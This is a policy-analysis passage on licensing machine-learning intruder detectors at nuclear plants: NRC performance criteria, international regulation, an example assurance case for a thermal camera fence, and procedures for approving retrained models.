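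Lighting illustrates the case for performance criteria. A thermal camera needs no lamps, so a plant that relies on one may be paying for lighting that does not help detection. Fixed rules also favour the equipment that existed when the agency wrote them. In its press release, NRC (2026) presents the change as a way to support advanced reactors and reduce unnecessary burdens.

Compliance with fixed rules is easier to check, however. An inspector can measure a strip of ground with a tape measure and the lighting with a meter, but checking a claim of 90% detection takes many test crossings in different weather. Clear ground also helps operators and guards when the detector fails for any reason.

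The NRC argues that better detection and assessment technology has greatly reduced or eliminated the need for clear areas to identify intruders. DMA is a poor example, because Sandia's small-reactor design needs a wider cleared strip than a traditional perimeter does. Some sites may be able to do without a clear strip, but the published DMA tests don't show that they can.

Performance criteria also make testing more important, but the proposal would reduce some of it. Plants would run two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each member of a shift would take part in a mock attack once every three years instead of every year. The NRC considers plants' training programmes mature enough for this, and each plant would still hold at least one full exercise a year. Separately, the commissioners decided in April to phase out NRC-led drills by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves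 overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Plants will lead the drills while the agency observes. These exercises mainly test guards, but they also let outsiders see whether the sensors, operators and guards work together.

On balance, performance criteria suit learned detectors better than fixed rules, since no rule could list all the conditions in which a trained model might fail. The NRC should still keep a few requirements that an inspector can check in a day. It could require a recorded model version, test crossings in every segment, and one alarm path that bypasses the model.

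The proposal could also affect identity checks, because it would let plants replace numbered badges with another personnel identification system. A plant that switched to face recognition would need the much lower false match rate that identification requires.

### Canada, Britain, the European Union and the IAEA

In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It proposes matching the level of scrutiny to the consequences of a failure and to how autonomously the AI acts. On that basis, software that labels alarms for an operator would need less evidence than software that suppresses them. The paper also covers human factors, system design and management of the AI throughout its life. Its principles are not legally binding, and it sets no minimum performance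 requirements for a detector.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation already judges security plans mainly by their outcomes. A British site therefore has fewer fixed perimeter rules to seek exemptions from, but it must do more of the work of justifying its equipment.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, could apply to several security uses. Its list of high-risk systems includes safety components in the electricity supply, remote biometric identification and software that monitors workers' behaviour. The list excludes biometric verification that only confirms a claimed identity, so a face reader that checks a badge holder would probably face lighter duties than one that compares a face with everyone on file. The act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and a private plant would need legal advice on whether its perimeter qualifies. The high-risk duties were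 due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so buyers should check the current date.

In 2025, the IAEA approved a research project on securing AI applications. Its coordinated research projects bring together institutes from several countries and usually take some years, so an applicant should not wait for the results. Shared methods for testing a model against tampering would be especially useful to countries whose regulators have few AI specialists.

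### An assurance case for one camera

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Such a case would help with any of these regulators. The example below covers a thermal camera system that raises its own alarms along a fence with 20 zones. Each zone also has a microwave link wired directly to the alarm station.

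| Part of the case | Example | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In every zone, the system senses at least 90% of people crossing by each listed movement, at 95% confidence, when visibility is at least 150 metres | An average that hides a weak zone or movement |
| Argument | The camera covers the whole zone, the tests include the hardest crossings, and the installed model is the one tested | An assumption that nobody has checked |
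| Evidence | Crossings in each zone, a year of alarm records, an adversarial test, an independent report | Tests by the developer alone, or of an older version |
| Operating limits | Visibility, temperature contrast and snow depth | Conditions that the system cannot measure |
| Fallback | The microwave link, with guards to check its alarms | A shared power supply or network |
| Change control | Tests and approval before any new model goes into use | A remote update by the vendor |
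| Cyber protection | Signed model files, a separate network and logged access | A maintenance laptop or stolen password |

The claim covers only sensing. To establish the site's overall probability of detection, the licensee also has to show that operators judge the alarms correctly and that guards have time to respond.

The claim covers every zone, so one failure defeats it. The site therefore needs 30 successful crossings using each movement in each zone, and it cannot keep retesting failed zones until they pass.

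Operating limits are useful only if staff know when the site has crossed them. A heated marker at the far end of each zone would give the software a simple check. If the marker disappears from the image, the system should warn the operator and switch to the fallback.

The choice of fallback matters because bad weather can affect guards as well as cameras. The 1997 guide accepts fixed guard posts for assessment if each guard watches only one direction. If fog reduced visibility below the limit for 200 hours a year, twenty guards would need to work a total of 4,000 hours, or about two full-time jobs, and in thick fog they could not see to the end of their zones. A microwave link can still sense a person there if it has passed its own tests. Someone would have to go out and check each alarm, so the vulnerability assessment needs to include that delay.

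The cyber part of the case can follow the new rules for Part 53 plants, which require protection against attacks that alter data or software, block access to them or disrupt the equipment. The rules clearly cover the model file when it performs a required security function. It is less clear how far they apply to a vendor's training servers, so the contract should specify how those servers must be protected.

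### Approving updates after the first licence

Retraining can change how a detector behaves in every zone at once. Under the draft guide, plants would record adjustable settings and justify later changes, and the same record can cover model versions. American plants may change their security plans without prior approval if the change does not make the plans less effective. A plant must test a retrained model to know whether it meets this condition.

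A workable approach is to match the level of approval to the type of change. If a software fix does not change the model file and gives the same results on all stored crossings, the site can approve it. If the vendor retrains the model for the same camera and operating limits, the site should also stage new crossings in the worst known conditions, and the head of security should sign the result before the plant informs the NRC. Adding a new type of sensor, widening the operating limits or removing the fallback should require a new assurance case and the NRC's prior approval.

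The NRC could also approve the update procedure, including the tests and pass marks, so it would not have to review every retrained model. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI. Updates would be quicker, but the NRC would need to inspect the records and sometimes repeat a test, because a plant under pressure to restore service might otherwise approve a poor result.

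A frozen model is easier to license because the tested version stays in use. But the site changes around it, as trees grow, cameras age and new buildings appear. Suppose a model starts with a 96% probability of sensing and loses two percentage points a year. After three years it is down to 90%, with no margin left. Updates can restore the lost performance, but each one may introduce a fault that the tests miss. If that risk is 2% per update and the faults are independent, the chance of at least one such fault over three years is

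1 − 0.98^36 ≈ 52% with monthly updates

1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 6% with yearly updates

With these invented figures, a yearly update is better than a monthly one or none. A site can use its routine crossings to estimate how fast performance is declining, and should update sooner if the decline is faster than expected.

Before each update, the new model can run beside the approved one for several months without controlling any alarms. Operators can measure how many nuisance alarms it would raise in real weather, while the approved model continues to protect the fence. Urgent security fixes cannot wait that long, so the vendor should keep the model file separate from the rest of the software. The site can then fix the software without changing the detector.
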